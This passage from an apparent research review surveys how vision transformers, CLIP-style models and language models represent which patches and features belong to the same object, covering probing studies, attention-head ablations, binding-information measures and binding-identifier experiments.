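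The floor of 0.43, the probability for distant patches of one object, is hard to interpret because Singal does not report the corresponding figure for equally distant patches of two objects. If that figure were 0.1, the model would be binding distant parts of an object quite well. If it were 0.4, the floor would mostly reflect the probe's general tendency to output "same". CLIP's overall AUC of 0.85 does not distinguish these cases, because it includes the nearby pairs.

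Sensitivity to distance does not show that a system fails to represent objects, since people are sensitive to it too. Adeli, Ahn and colleagues (2023), in *Affinity-based Attention in Self-supervised Transformers Predicts Dynamics of Object Grouping in Humans*, asked 72 students whether two dots on a photograph lay on the same object. When the dots were on one object, students answered more slowly the further apart they were, but distance made no difference when the dots were on two objects. The researchers interpret this as attention spreading gradually through an object from the first dot. Responses were also slower when a picture contained several objects of the same category. However, the distance comparison covers only response times on correct trials, whereas Singal's probe becomes less accurate as distance increases.

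### Size, category, parts and occlusion

If the signal weakens with distance, it should be less reliable for large objects. Singal found that accuracy on same-object pairs falls steadily from 97.5% for objects of 2 to 4 patches to 61.6% for objects of more than 64, and attributes this to the distant pairs that large objects contain. Distance may not be the whole explanation, because even the closest pairs in the DINOv3 table score only 0.74, compared with Singal's 97.5% for the smallest objects. The table leaves out objects smaller than 8 patches, so either the two results come from different measurements or very small objects have an advantage that distance does not explain.

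The effect of category bears more directly on whether the signal represents individual objects. The probe should classify patches from two different objects as different even when the objects share a category, but it does so 12 to 13 percentage points less often than when the categories differ. The gap is 12.6 points after matching pairs for distance and 13.1 after matching for size, so neither distance nor size explains it. A classifier that thresholds the similarity of two tokens has a gap of only 4.8 points in DINOv2 and 6.0 in DINOv3. On COCO, the probe's gap is 10.5 points after matching for size, and it rises to 27.8 among objects under 24 patches. Small objects of the same category are often close together, like people in a crowd, so proximity may contribute to the 27.8-point gap.

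Singal infers that the floor reflects category, meaning that beyond a certain distance two patches are linked because both show a car. The evidence is indirect. The gap and the floor rise and fall roughly together through the network, a pattern Singal calls illustrative. But Singal measured only four layers per model, and in DINOv2 the floor is highest at the first while the gap peaks at the second (13.5 points, against 6.7, 6.8 and 4.0 at the others).

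The trained probe's larger gap may also come from its training. Pairs from two objects of the same category are rare in photographs, so a probe can improve its accuracy by treating a shared category as evidence for "same". Tartaglini and Lepori trained a probe on identical blobs, which can't be told apart by category, and it was right 90 to 99% of the time. The tokens can therefore contain information that separates two objects of the same category, at least in simple drawings, even when a probe trained on photographs uses little of it.

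An earlier study found signs of the same deficit without a trained probe. In *Understanding Self-Supervised Features for Learning Unsupervised Instance Segmentation*, Engstler, Melas-Kyriazi and Rupprecht (2023) clustered the keys in the last attention layer of several models and compared the clusters with the annotated objects in COCO. For objects with no others of their category in the picture, the original DINO reached a recall of 21.0% and MAE 16.8%. For objects with one other of the same category, DINO fell to 5.9% and MAE to 8.6%. Busier pictures probably explain some of the fall, but they would not reverse the order of the models. With finer clustering, DINO's clusters tended to divide objects into meaningful parts, while MAE's divided the image by location. The researchers think this explains MAE's advantage, which would mean that MAE separates two dogs because they are in different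 places.

Singal also used ADE20K's part annotations to test pairs in which one patch lies on a part, such as a mug's handle, and the other on the whole mug. The probe groups these patches as often as two patches within the whole, and far more often than patches of unrelated objects, so it does not treat every distinct part as a separate object. This is weaker evidence of how the model itself divides the scene, because the probe was trained on masks of whole objects, which probably taught it to group a handle with its mug.

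The same-object signal at first appeared 8 to 10 points stronger for occluded objects than for fully visible ones. After matching for size, the difference was 0.3 points in DINOv3 and −1.3 in DINOv2. Singal attributes the original effect to occluded objects in ADE20K tending to be larger and more central. That fits poorly with the finding that accuracy falls as objects get larger, which would lower the score for occluded objects. The mismatch may arise because the occlusion measure includes different-object pairs, or because position in the image matters more than size. The test also compares whole objects labeled "occluded" and does not isolate pairs of patches on opposite sides of the occluder, which would be the harder case. Huang and colleagues include occlusion among the conditions in which they test whether models represent which features go together.

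### Broken outlines

In the early twentieth century, Gestalt psychologists described cues that people use to group what they see into wholes. Two of these are nearness and likeness. Another is continuity, the tendency to group elements that form an unbroken curve. To test whether vision models use continuity, Tartaglini and Lepori drew two copies of a random blob on a plain background. The gap between the blobs was 5 to 12 pixels, less than the width of a patch, so patches on the facing edges of the two blobs could be as close as neighbouring patches within one blob.

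They trained the quadratic probe on intact blobs and tested it on new intact blobs and two scrambled versions. In one version, each patch was rotated by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and in the other, each blob's patches were shuffled. They repeated the experiment with open curves 6 pixels thick. The table gives the accuracy at the best layer, using the higher of the two results for the scrambled images.

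| Model | Blobs, intact | Blobs, scrambled | Curves, intact | Curves, scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 91.2% | 85.1% | 86.9% | 76.3% |
| DINOv2 | 98.7% | 87.2% | 97.3% | 80.7% |
| MAE | 99.0% | 87.3% | 95.3% | 79.2% |
| Supervised, 16-pixel patches | 95.5% | 84.7% | 89.4% | 77.7% |
| Supervised, 32-pixel patches | 95.5% | 83.6% | 90.9% | 75.3% |
| CLIP, 16-pixel patches | 91.3% | 81.3% | 89.9% | 80.5% |
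| CLIP, 32-pixel patches | 90.4% | 82.8% | 87.2% | 76.0% |

Intact outlines add 6 to 12 points for blobs and 9 to 17 for curves. The probe never trained on scrambled images, so some of this difference may be due to unfamiliar input rather than lost continuity. Training a probe on scrambled images would show how much.

After scrambling, accuracy on blobs is still 31 to 37 points above the baseline of 50.1%, and most of that must come from where the patches lie. Scrambling barely changes the inside of a blob, since a uniform red patch looks the same after it is rotated or swapped with another uniform red patch. To tell which blob such a patch belongs to, the probe needs information about where the patch lies, either its own coordinates or information gathered from the patches around it.

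The results for curves fit this explanation. Curves are too thin to have an interior, so scrambling disrupts nearly every patch, and accuracy is mostly lower than for scrambled blobs. A high score on identical twins is not enough to show that a model has traced their outlines, because much of the score would remain without any outline to trace. Measuring how much of it comes from nearness alone would require another baseline, a classifier given only the two patches' coordinates.

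### Attention heads that respond to continuity

Tartaglini and Lepori also looked for the parts of the models that detect continuous outlines. They took an image of a single blob, chose a patch on its edge, and shifted it step by step so that its piece of the outline moved out of line with the pieces on either side. For each attention head, they recorded the strongest attention from the neighbouring edge patches to the shifted one. They then repeated the measurement with the patch rotated by 90 or 270 degrees, which breaks the outline even when the patch is in its proper place. The sensitivity index S(t) at displacement t is the attention to the unrotated patch divided by the attention to the rotated one, with a minimum of 1. For example, if the attention is 0.24 for the aligned patch and 0.03 for the rotated one, S(0) = 8.

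Heads with a high index respond most strongly when the outline lines up, and more weakly as the patch moves away. Most of these heads are in the first four layers. Two untrained models had an index of 1 everywhere except in the first layer, so the high-index heads in later layers must result from training. The index is a ratio, so it does not measure how much attention is involved. Weights of 0.004 and 0.0005 would also give 8.

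The same heads tend to score highly on blobs, curves and photographed objects from ImageNet. Across the 144 heads of each model, the correlation between scores on two sets of images averages 0.66. Part of this could reflect depth, if heads in early layers score higher than those in late layers on every kind of image. A correlation within each layer would be more convincing. Sabri and colleagues found that two other properties of DINOv2's heads had a correlation of 0.38 across the whole network but only 0.06 within layers.

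To test whether the heads contribute to the same-object signal, Tartaglini and Lepori replaced the output of the five most sensitive heads before a given layer with its average, which removes what they had computed about the particular image. At the layer they highlight for each model, this reduced the probe's accuracy more on intact shapes than on scrambled ones, as expected if the heads supply information about outlines. They also removed 20 random sets of heads, with the same number in each layer, and found that removing the continuity heads usually had a more selective effect than removing random ones in at least one layer per model.

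That standard is lenient because each model has twelve layers. If it means beating three quarters of the random sets, an arbitrary set of heads would pass in at least one of twelve independent layers about 97% of the time (1 − 0.75¹²). The layers are not independent, so the true figure is lower, but choosing the best layer still favours a positive result. Tartaglini and Lepori call the ablations "positive, but somewhat preliminary" and point out that many models have more than five plausible continuity heads, some of which probably ended up in the random sets.

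*Locating and Editing Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (Arnold and Gröbner, 2026) reports a clearer effect from a single head in a related experiment on BEiT, a model trained to fill in hidden patches. The researchers hid the notch of a dart-shaped figure, so the model could either restore the notch or fill it in to make a triangle. BEiT's prediction normally favours the triangle, but reducing one first-layer head to 0.3 of its normal strength shifted the prediction towards the notch. They found this effect by trying several heads and a range of strengths, but they measured it in the model's own output, not through a probe. The experiment concerns convexity, another Gestalt cue, and not whether two patches belong to one object.

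### Location, category and object codes in vision encoders

Both sets of experiments suggest that location contributes substantially to the same-object signal. It can do so only if a probe can read location from the tokens, and models differ greatly in how well this works. In *What DINO saw*, Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict a patch's coordinates from the final tokens. They used microscope images of materials, which have no sky or ground to indicate position. The probes explained 97% of the variation in the coordinates for a small DINOv3 model, 76% for DINOv2-Base and 79% for MAE, but only 12% for CLIP and 7% for a supervised model.

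Cuttano, Trivigno and colleagues (2026) found in *INSID3* that DINOv3 patches from the left side of one image tend to match patches from the left side of an unrelated image, whatever they show. The effect is much weaker in DINOv2. They remove the positional component when matching patches between images but keep it when grouping patches within one image, where they find it useful. So a location code can help group an object's patches without being a code for that object.

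The low figures for CLIP and the supervised model seem to conflict with their 81 to 85% accuracy on scrambled blobs, but the difference is probably due to layer depth. Pawlowsky and colleagues took their figures from the output, whereas the supervised models do best on blobs around their first two layers, and CLIP with 16-pixel patches does best before its fourth layer. These models could use location in early layers and lose it in later ones.

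Li and colleagues found that coordinates become harder to recover in late layers, but DINOv2 loses less positional information than they suggested. Pawlowsky and colleagues also saw individual entries of DINOv2's tokens become less positional with depth, but a probe that used all the entries recovered position about equally well at every depth. Late layers may still encode coarse position when exact coordinates are harder to recover.

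A category code accounts for the extra "same" answers that Singal found for two objects of a kind, but it can't explain the whole signal because it would not distinguish identical blobs. That leaves an object code, which neither Singal's experiments nor Tartaglini and Lepori's can isolate. Singal compares distant pairs with near pairs, and same-category pairs with different-category pairs, but reports no direct comparison between patches of one object and equally distant patches of two similar objects. In the blob experiment, patches of one blob are closer together on average than patches of two different blobs, so distance could contribute to the result.

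Sabri and colleagues tested the same-object signal within one category, with distance and direction matched. Plain similarity between tokens gave an AUC of only 0.55 to 0.63 across eight models, so the tokens of an object resemble each other mostly because they share a category and are close together. The best attention heads reached between 0.62 and 0.81. Information about individual objects is therefore present, but concentrated in a few heads and hard to detect in the tokens themselves.

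The computation in these heads also shows why object and location are so difficult to separate. For each patch, Sabri and colleagues calculated the average position a head attends to, which they called the patch's address. In one DINOv2 head, patches of the same object tend to share an address. When two patches were on different body parts of people in a group, such as a head and a torso, their addresses distinguished same-person from different-person pairs with an AUC of 0.935, compared with 0.651 for token similarity. Attention to nearby patches alone does not explain this. In a separate test on objects of one category, real addresses reached 0.870, while artificial addresses from attention that weakened only with distance reached 0.518, hardly better than chance. The head uses a pair of image coordinates to represent which person a patch belongs to, because it gives all of that person's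 patches the same position, where an ordinary location code would give each patch its own.

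## How much patches and summary vectors say about which features go together

A same-object signal between patches does not show that a model has linked the object's features, such as "red" and "car". Li and colleagues looked for the signal in pairs of tokens, but a single token can encode both "blue" and "circle", and so can a summary vector, which has no patches to compare. Huang and colleagues therefore measured how far a representation determines which features occur together in a picture.

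### Binding information in bits

They describe a scene with two lists of zeros and ones. The feature code, F, has an entry for each feature, which is 1 if the feature appears anywhere in the picture. The object code, O, has an entry for each combination of features that could make up an object, such as "blue circle", which is 1 if the picture contains that object. O determines F, since a list of the objects also tells us which features are present, but F does not determine O. For a representation Z, such as a summary vector or a set of patch tokens, the binding information is

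I(O;Z) = H(O) − H(O|Z).

H(O) is the uncertainty about the object code before we look at Z, and H(O|Z) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Both are in bits, and a choice between two equally likely options has an uncertainty of one bit. A representation can reduce the uncertainty just by recording features, so the researchers also define a version that leaves out what the features explain:

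I(O;Z|F) = I(O;Z) − I(F;Z).

Dividing the two quantities by their largest possible values, H(O) and H(O|F), gives shares that we can compare across sets of images.

With two colours, red and blue, and two shapes, square and circle, four objects are possible. If each picture shows two different objects, there are six equally likely pictures, so H(O) = log₂6 ≈ 2.58 bits. The features alone identify four of the six. For example, only one picture has no blue. The other two, a red square with a blue circle and a blue square with a red circle, contain all four features, and choosing between them takes one more bit. This happens a third of the time, so H(O|F) is ⅓ bit. A representation that lists the features perfectly but has no information about how they pair up therefore has 2.25 of the 2.58 bits, or 87% of the binding information H(O), but 0% of the conditional version, H(O|F).

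The share of the missing information that a representation supplies is also usually lower than its accuracy. If a representation gives the right pairing in 90% of the ambiguous pictures, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain per picture, so it supplies only 53% of the missing bit.

The definition allows location to count as a feature, but the experiments label objects only by properties such as colour and shape. Moving the objects doesn't change O, so we can't tell from a high score whether the information is attached to objects or to places.

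### The summary token and the full set of patch tokens

To test DINOv2-Large, Huang and colleagues drew images with 18 objects each. For each image, they chose six of eight colours and six of eight shapes, picked 18 of the 36 possible combinations, and placed one object of each at random without overlap. The test images used selections of colours and shapes that did not occur in training, although individual combinations such as "red square" did.

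The probes estimate whether each possible object is in the picture, given the correct answers for the objects earlier in the list. Apart from sampling error, their total loss is at least H(O|Z), so subtracting that loss from H(O), which is 39.9 bits here, gives a lower bound on the binding information.

| Representation | Probe | Binding information | Share of total | Share beyond features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
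| Summary token | Linear | 5.7 bits | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Summary token | Quadratic | 17.9 bits | 44.9% | 37.9% |
| Summary token | Four-layer network | 19.4 bits | 48.5% | 42.4% |
| All patch tokens | Attention, then quadratic | 36.8 bits | 92.2% | 94.1% |

By this measure, the summary token holds less than half of the binding information, and the patch tokens hold nearly all of it. The gap in accuracy is smaller. The best probe on the summary token correctly predicts whether an object is present about 90% of the time, compared with 99% for the patch tokens and 72% for always answering "absent".

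The last column is not a strict lower bound, because the share beyond features comes out too high if the second probe, which reads the features, misses some of the feature information in the representation. The feature probes' losses were at most 1.6 bits out of a possible 32.9, so this error is at most about five percentage points.

The quadratic probe recovers much more from the summary token than a linear probe, which detects little beyond a list of features. The quadratic probe loses only 2.4 bits when all red objects share one set of weights for "red" and all squares share another for "square". Much of the information therefore seems to follow a common rule for combining a colour with a shape.

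The high share in the patch tokens is partly expected. The pixels contain all of the binding information, and Huang and colleagues prove that later layers can only preserve or lose it. The patch tokens also contain hundreds of times as many numbers as the summary token. It is more informative that a simple probe can recover the information. For each possible object, the probe learns a query, uses it to compute an attention-weighted average of the patch tokens, and applies a quadratic readout to that average to get the answer. When the object is present, the largest weight almost always falls on a patch that shows it. The probe therefore locates a red square, for example, by its content and reads the features there. As with any probe, this does not show that the model itself uses the information.

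### More features and hidden objects

Their further comparisons join the summary token to the average of the patch tokens, so they test summary vectors rather than the full set of tokens. In CLIP, this vector captures a smaller share of the binding information beyond features as the number of colours and shapes grows from one to seven each. At seven of each, it captures 47.7% of about 43 bits, or about 20 bits. This is still more binding information than it could hold for scenes with two colours and two shapes, which never require more than four bits. The richer scenes can also contain more objects, up to 24, so the smaller share may reflect crowding as well as variety.

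On these images CLIP is ahead of DINOv2-Large, which scores 41.8%. CLIP also leads by 68.1% to 61.0% on CLEVR, a set of computer-rendered scenes of simple solids. Li and colleagues found the opposite order for grouping patches in photographs, where DINOv2 was well ahead. So a model can have a strong same-object signal without having the best summary of which features go together. Captions often name a colour together with its object, which may help CLIP here. But on photographs labeled with common attributes, DINOv2 leads with 47.0%, compared with 39.9% for CLIP, or 45.6% when CLIP receives larger images.

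Huang and colleagues tested occlusion by lowering the camera in CLEVR scenes, so that objects increasingly hid one another. The share of binding information beyond features in DINOv2-Large fell from 58.7% to 45.0%. Singal, by contrast, matched objects for size and found that occlusion had almost no effect on patch grouping.

Both results can be right. Singal's probe compares visible patches, and matching for size removes one of the main effects of occlusion, which is to leave an object with fewer visible patches. In the most occluded CLEVR example, a red cube covers nearly all of a grey one, so the image shows too little of the grey cube for any representation to recover its shape. A mostly hidden object also contributes less to the average of the patch tokens. Lowering the camera changes the perspective too, so occlusion may not account for the whole decline. Running the attention probe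 on all the patch tokens of the same scenes would show how much of the loss arises in the summary vector.

### One frozen encoder, four readouts

Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan (2026), in *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models*, isolated the effect of the summary by keeping the encoder fixed and varying only how they read it. Their main encoder was SigLIP, which, like CLIP, learned to match images with captions. They compared its own summary vector, a plain average of its patch tokens, a learned attention readout and an oracle. The attention readout computes

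z = Σ αᵢxᵢ, with α = softmax(q·x̂ᵢ/T),

where xᵢ is a patch token, x̂ᵢ is the same token after normalisation, q is a learned query and T controls how sharply the weights concentrate. It learns from the correct answers alone, with no information about where the target is. The oracle receives the target's location. A small classifier of the same design follows each readout.

In the main task, each image contains one target, a circle or upright triangle in red, yellow or purple, among 10 to 50 other objects. The classifier must name the target's colour and shape. Some of the other objects share the target's colour and others share its shape, but none combines one of the three target colours with one of the two target shapes. The researchers also made edited copies in which the target exchanges its colour, its shape or both with other objects, so the number of objects of each colour and each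 shape stays the same but the right answer changes. Paired accuracy counts a case as correct only if the classifier is right on both the original and the edited image.

| Readout | Colour and shape | Shape only, all objects black | Colours in photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP's summary vector | 3.2% | 53.6% | 3.8% |
| Average of patch tokens | 3.5% | 58.9% | 4.3% |
| Learned attention | 93.5% | 93.7% | 17.0% |
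| Oracle | 99.3% | 97.9% | 33.0% |
| Chance | 2.8% | 25% | 1% |

All four readouts were at least 99.6% accurate when the coloured target appeared alone, so the failures come from the other objects in the scene. The two global readouts can score near chance even if their classifiers are not guessing. On the original images, the classifier that used the average was right 45 to 66% of the time, depending on the number of objects. If it gives the same answer to the original and the edited image, it must be wrong on one of them, so the low paired accuracy shows that it mostly ignored the exchange.

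The classifier seems to have relied on counts across the whole scene. Its accuracy rose from 38% to 67% when there were three objects of the target's shape in other colours instead of one, and fell from 67% to 42% when there were three objects of the opposite shape. The attention readout stayed above 97% throughout. CLIP and the newer SigLIP 2 gave similar results, with at most 8.7% paired accuracy for global readouts and at least 97% for learned attention.

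The test on photographs uses pairs of questions about two objects of the same kind, such as "What color is the above animal?" and its counterpart for the animal below. Here, the query depends on the question. A classifier given only the question scored 2.3%, so the global vectors added about two points. Learned attention scored 17%, roughly four times as high as the global vectors but still low. If the two answers were independent, 17% would correspond to about 41% accuracy on each question.

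The task is difficult partly because the colour labels are noisy and many objects have several colours. The oracle's 33% is also not a true ceiling for what the patch tokens contain. The main text describes the oracle as an average of the tokens in the target's region, but the appendix says the researchers cut the object out of the photograph, enlarged it to the full input size and encoded it separately. This gave the encoder a close-up that it didn't have in the other conditions.

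### Dilution and cancellation

Michalkiewicz and colleagues explain the failure of the average by dilution. Suppose an edit changes M of the N patch tokens and leaves the others almost untouched. If Δxᵢ is the change in token i, the average changes by

Δz = (1/N) Σ Δxᵢ ≈ (M/N)·Δx̄,

where Δx̄ is the mean change over the M affected tokens. SigLIP's input is 384 pixels wide and its patches are 14 pixels wide, which gives 27 rows of 27, or N = 729. The paper gives the target's size as 14 pixels, which would fit in a single patch, but the appendix shows that this is half its width. The target is about 28 pixels across, so it fills roughly two patches by two and touches three by three if it straddles the grid. M is therefore between about 4 and 9, and the average moves by only 0.5 to 1.2% of the change at the target. An attention readout that puts 90% of its weight on the target would preserve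 90% of the change, at least 70 times as much.

Dilution does damage only because the rest of the scene varies too. Otherwise, a classifier could simply scale up the weakened signal. The researchers divided how much the readout varies when only the other objects change by how much it changes when the target's colour or shape does. For the average, this ratio rises from 7.0 with 10 to 19 other objects to 15.4 with 40 or more, while for learned attention it stays near 0.3.

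The average fails mainly because the target is one object among many, not because it is small. If all objects are equally large and K of them vary independently, each contributes a variance proportional to (M/N)², for a total proportional to K(M/N)². The squared change from editing the target is also proportional to (M/N)², so M/N cancels when the total variance is divided by it, and the ratio is proportional to K. The measured ratio also grows with K, but somewhat more slowly than this predicts.

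The way the researchers edited the images probably makes the average look even worse. The derivation assumes that only the target changes, but in the main task another object changes in the opposite direction. Suppose a red circle and a yellow star exchange colours. If each token were a colour vector plus a shape vector, the sum would be (red + circle) + (yellow + star) before the exchange and (yellow + circle) + (red + star) after it. These sums are equal, so the average would stay the same however large the objects were. The exchange can change the average only if the tokens contain something specific to the combination "red circle".

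The task with black objects supports this explanation. The edit changes only the target's shape, so no other object can cancel the change. The target is about half as wide as in the colour task, and other objects can be more than eleven times its size, yet the average reaches 58.9%, or 45% of the way from chance to perfect. In the colour task, it gets less than 1% of the way. The comparison is only suggestive, because the black-object task also has two possible answers instead of six and no lures.

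### Whether CLIP treats images as bags of features

Early tests of CLIP found the same insensitivity to exchanged features. *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* (2022) gave it rendered images with five possible labels for each. CLIP chose correctly 92% of the time with one object in the image, but only 31% with two, which the paper describes as close to chance. The errors suggest that CLIP detected the features but not which ones belonged together. Two of the four wrong labels mixed the features of the two objects, such as "red sphere" for a red cube and a yellow sphere. A system that only listed features would rate these two labels and the right one equally, and would be right a third of the time. CLIP's 31% is close to that, and only 1.5% of its errors had both the colour and the shape wrong.

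In *When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave like Bags-of-Words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) gave models a photograph and two captions that differed only in which object had which attribute. CLIP chose the right caption 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers attributed this to CLIP's training, in which it learns to pick out the caption that belongs to an image. Most models did this almost as well when the researchers shuffled the words of the captions, so this training does little to teach a model which attribute goes with which object. Not every model had this weakness, since BLIP, another model of images and text, scored 88% on the same test.

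Both tests compare an image vector with a text vector, so they can't show where the information is lost. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, probed each vector separately. In CLEVR scenes with two objects, a linear probe on the image vector named the colour of a given object with 96% accuracy, and a probe on the text vector was right every time. Guessing between the two colours present would give 50%, so the paper's control is a better comparison than its 12% chance level. The control, an image encoder trained to record attributes without linking them to objects, reached 66%. The image probe's accuracy fell from about 90% with two objects to about 60% with many.

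Some of this information does not depend on training, apparently because even a random network preserves many differences between simple pictures. In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) could identify the objects in synthetic scenes from CLIP's image vector 96% of the time and from an untrained encoder's vector 71% of the time.

Koishigarina and colleagues tested whether the image and text vectors merely fail to match by multiplying the text vectors by a single learned matrix, trained on deliberately mixed-up captions. On CLEVR, accuracy at choosing between the right and the mixed-up caption rose from 58% to 95%. On the photographs used by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, it rose only from 63% to 69%, close to the 71% from retraining all of CLIP. Mismatched vectors therefore explain the failure on simple scenes much better than the failure on photographs.

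Uselis and colleagues found that CLIP's vector for a scene with two objects is roughly the sum of one vector per object. This sum accounts for 75% of the variation in one set of images, or 84% if each object has a separate vector for each position, so even the summary vector seems to depend partly on where things are. They then trained small networks to predict the scene vector from a description of the objects. For combinations of features absent from training, the predicted image vectors contained the right features but identified the right objects less than 20% of the time. They conclude that CLIP has no simple rule for building "red cube" from "red" and "cube", which would make it hard for its image and text encoders to produce matching vectors for new combinations.

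This may still be compatible with the success of Huang and colleagues' shared weights for colours and shapes. Their probe was trained on every combination and only had to read objects out of DINOv2's vector, whereas Uselis and colleagues tried to predict whole vectors for new combinations. Withholding some combinations from the shared-weight probe's training would show whether the rule it learned extends to them.

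A single vector can, in principle, bind features to objects. Uselis and colleagues trained small models from scratch on symbolic descriptions of scenes with up to two objects. With 125,000 possible objects and vectors of 512 numbers, these models identified new combinations almost perfectly after training on 40% of the possibilities. The successful models' vectors fit a formula that multiplies the features' vectors together as well as adding them, so swapping two colours changes the total. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) instead traces CLIP's failures to the geometry of its embedding space, in which every image and text is a unit vector and there are far more concepts than dimensions. Uselis and colleagues' results cover at most two objects, however, far fewer than the 18 in Huang and colleagues' images.

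### What a reader of patch tokens still has to do

Patch tokens avoid the cancellation because they represent the contents of different places separately. If "red" and "circle" are in the same token, they probably belong to the same object, and the token needs no special component for "red circle". Even a single fixed query can then find the target in the colour task, for example by giving one point for any target colour and one for any target shape. The target scores two, and every other object scores at most one. The classifier can then read the colour and shape from the selected token. In Treisman and Gelade's theory, attention to a location similarly joins the features found there.

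The reader must still select a place before it combines the tokens. In the photographs, the learned attention put an average of 62% of its weight on one of the 729 patches, and the weights were about as concentrated as if they had been spread evenly over five patches. Full vision-language models receive the patch tokens and can select a place this way, but they still mix up attributes.

Location alone also doesn't always show which features go together. A patch in the middle of a large red square shows no corners, so its token can contain "square" only if the encoder has brought that information from the edges. Otherwise, whatever reads the tokens needs something like the same-object signal to find the square's other patches.

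Selecting by content also fails when two objects have the same content. A query for "red car" gives two identical cars similar weights, so the result blends both. To tell which car has a driver, the reader would also need their positions or their order.

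## Identifiers that link attributes to objects, in text and in images

To tell two identical red cars apart, a model needs a marker that does not depend on their appearance. A similar problem arises in text. If Alice lives in France and Bob in Thailand, the four names alone do not determine who lives where. Researchers first described a possible solution in language models, then looked for it in vision-language models.

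### A marker shared by a name and a country

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that a language model gives both members of a pair a common binding identifier, whatever those members are. In their main task, a text states that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and the model must name the city where one of them lives. They describe the activations at the k-th entity e (a name) and the k-th attribute a (a country) as sums:

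Γ_E(e, k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k)

Γ_A(a, k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)

Here f is the content, such as "Alice" or "France", and b is the identifier. The identifier consists of two vectors, one for names and one for countries, which both depend only on k. Alice and France have k = 0, and Bob and Thailand have k = 1. To answer a question about Bob, the model searches for the country with the same k as Bob.

Nobody can observe b_A(0) or b_A(1) alone, but subtracting activations gives their difference. The researchers subtracted the activation at the first country from the activation at the second and averaged the result over 500 samples. Because the countries vary from text to text, their content largely cancels out, leaving Δ_A = b_A(1) − b_A(0). The researchers then added Δ_A to the activation at "France" and subtracted it from the activation at "Thailand". If the hypothesis is right, this swaps the two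 countries' numbers, and the model should place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris.

Exchanging the countries' identifiers in LLaMA-30B reduced accuracy, measured against the original text, from 99% to 0% for the first person and from 100% to 3% for the second. A model that had only lost the link would score about 50% with two countries to choose from, so LLaMA-30B had paired each name with the other country. Exchanging the names' identifiers instead had the same effect. Exchanging both restored accuracy to 97% and 99%, because each name again shared an identifier with its own country. Using random vectors of the same length left accuracy at 97% or higher.

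Feng and Steinhardt also claim that the match does not depend on token position, the place of a word in the text. Their models use rotary encoding, so they could change the position that attention assigns to a stored activation without changing the activation. When they gradually swapped the positions of the two names, the answers barely changed. Countries became somewhat more probable the later they were placed, but this was true of every country, regardless of who lived there. The experiment shows that the model does not need token positions to match names with countries when it answers, but it does not show where the numbers come from, because the model had already numbered the pairs before the researchers moved anything. The numbers follow the order in which the pairs occur.

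The identifiers are fairly general. In texts with three pairs, identifiers from a task about coloured shapes gave 71% accuracy on the capitals task, compared with 88% for identifiers from the capitals task itself and 33% by chance. Identifiers from texts that list all the names before any of the countries gave 87%, so a name and its country don't have to be in the same sentence. The vectors also form a continuum, and mixtures of identifiers often work as identifiers too, but the model confuses two pairs when their identifiers are nearly the same. Feng and Steinhardt found a question-answering task in which the model used a different mechanism.

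### Order of mention and two other links

If the numbers follow the order of the pairs, they might simply record that order. In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) found a direction in the model's activations that tracks order of mention. Their texts list seven things in seven boxes: the coffee is in Box Z, the stone in Box M, the map in Box H, and so on. The direction is found in the activation at the box's letter when the model reads a question about that box. As the researchers moved the activation for Box Z along this direction, Llama 2 named the stone instead of the coffee, then the map, and continued down the list, although it sometimes skipped or repeated an item.

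Filler words at the start of a text shift every token but leave the order unchanged. The value along the direction hardly correlated with the amount of filler, so it represents order rather than token position. The same pattern appeared when the text mentioned a thing and a box without relating them. The direction therefore encodes order, which can be used for binding because a thing and its box usually have the same rank.

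Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, showed that order alone is not enough for longer lists. In one example, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. The researchers replaced the activation at the last token with one from a second text, in which Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Ann. The model's answer then depends on what the copied activation contains.

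| Mechanism | What the copied activation contains | Answer in the first text |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second pair | Jam |
| Lexical | The word from the question, "Ann" | Ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to the answer, "pie" | Pie |

In lists of 20 groups, the positional mechanism dominated near both ends. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of Gemma 2 2B's behaviour, and the model often chose a neighbouring entry. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms compensated for much of this weakness. The same general pattern appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

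They also tried to predict the model's output probabilities. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, a formula with all three mechanisms scored 0.95, exact position alone scored 0.44, and a uniform guess scored about 0.50. The 0.44 understates the role of position, because an exact position puts all the probability on one entry. When the formula spread the probability over neighbouring entries, position alone scored 0.69 to 0.84. Position is therefore still a large part of the explanation, but it is least reliable in the middle of a long list. Most tests of binding identifiers, in text and in images, use only two or three pairs, which is too few to reveal this weakness.

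### Coloured solids and the text about them

Saravanan, Tapaswi and Gandhi (2025), in *Investigating Mechanisms for In-Context Vision Language Binding*, extended the hypothesis to images. They gave the model LLaVA-OneVision-7B rendered images of two solids, such as a green sphere and a red cube. The accompanying text states that the green object contains item P and the red object contains item I, and the question is which item the sphere contains. The text doesn't mention the shapes before the question, and the image doesn't show the items. The model must therefore connect the sphere in the image to "green object" in the text, and then to item P.

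The activations are now f_O(O) + b_O(k) at the patches of object O, f_C(C) + b_C(k) at the word for its colour C, and f_I(I) + b_I(k) at its item I. The sphere's patches, the word "green" and item P should all have the same number k.

In one experiment, the researchers replaced the sphere's activations in the language backbone with those of a different solid, such as a yellow cone, and kept everything else fixed. They then asked the model which item the cone contained. Before the replacement, it gave item I a slightly higher probability than item P. Afterwards, the cone had taken over the sphere's link to item P. Item P was now about 45 times as likely as item I, based on average log-probabilities, although the text mentions no yellow object.

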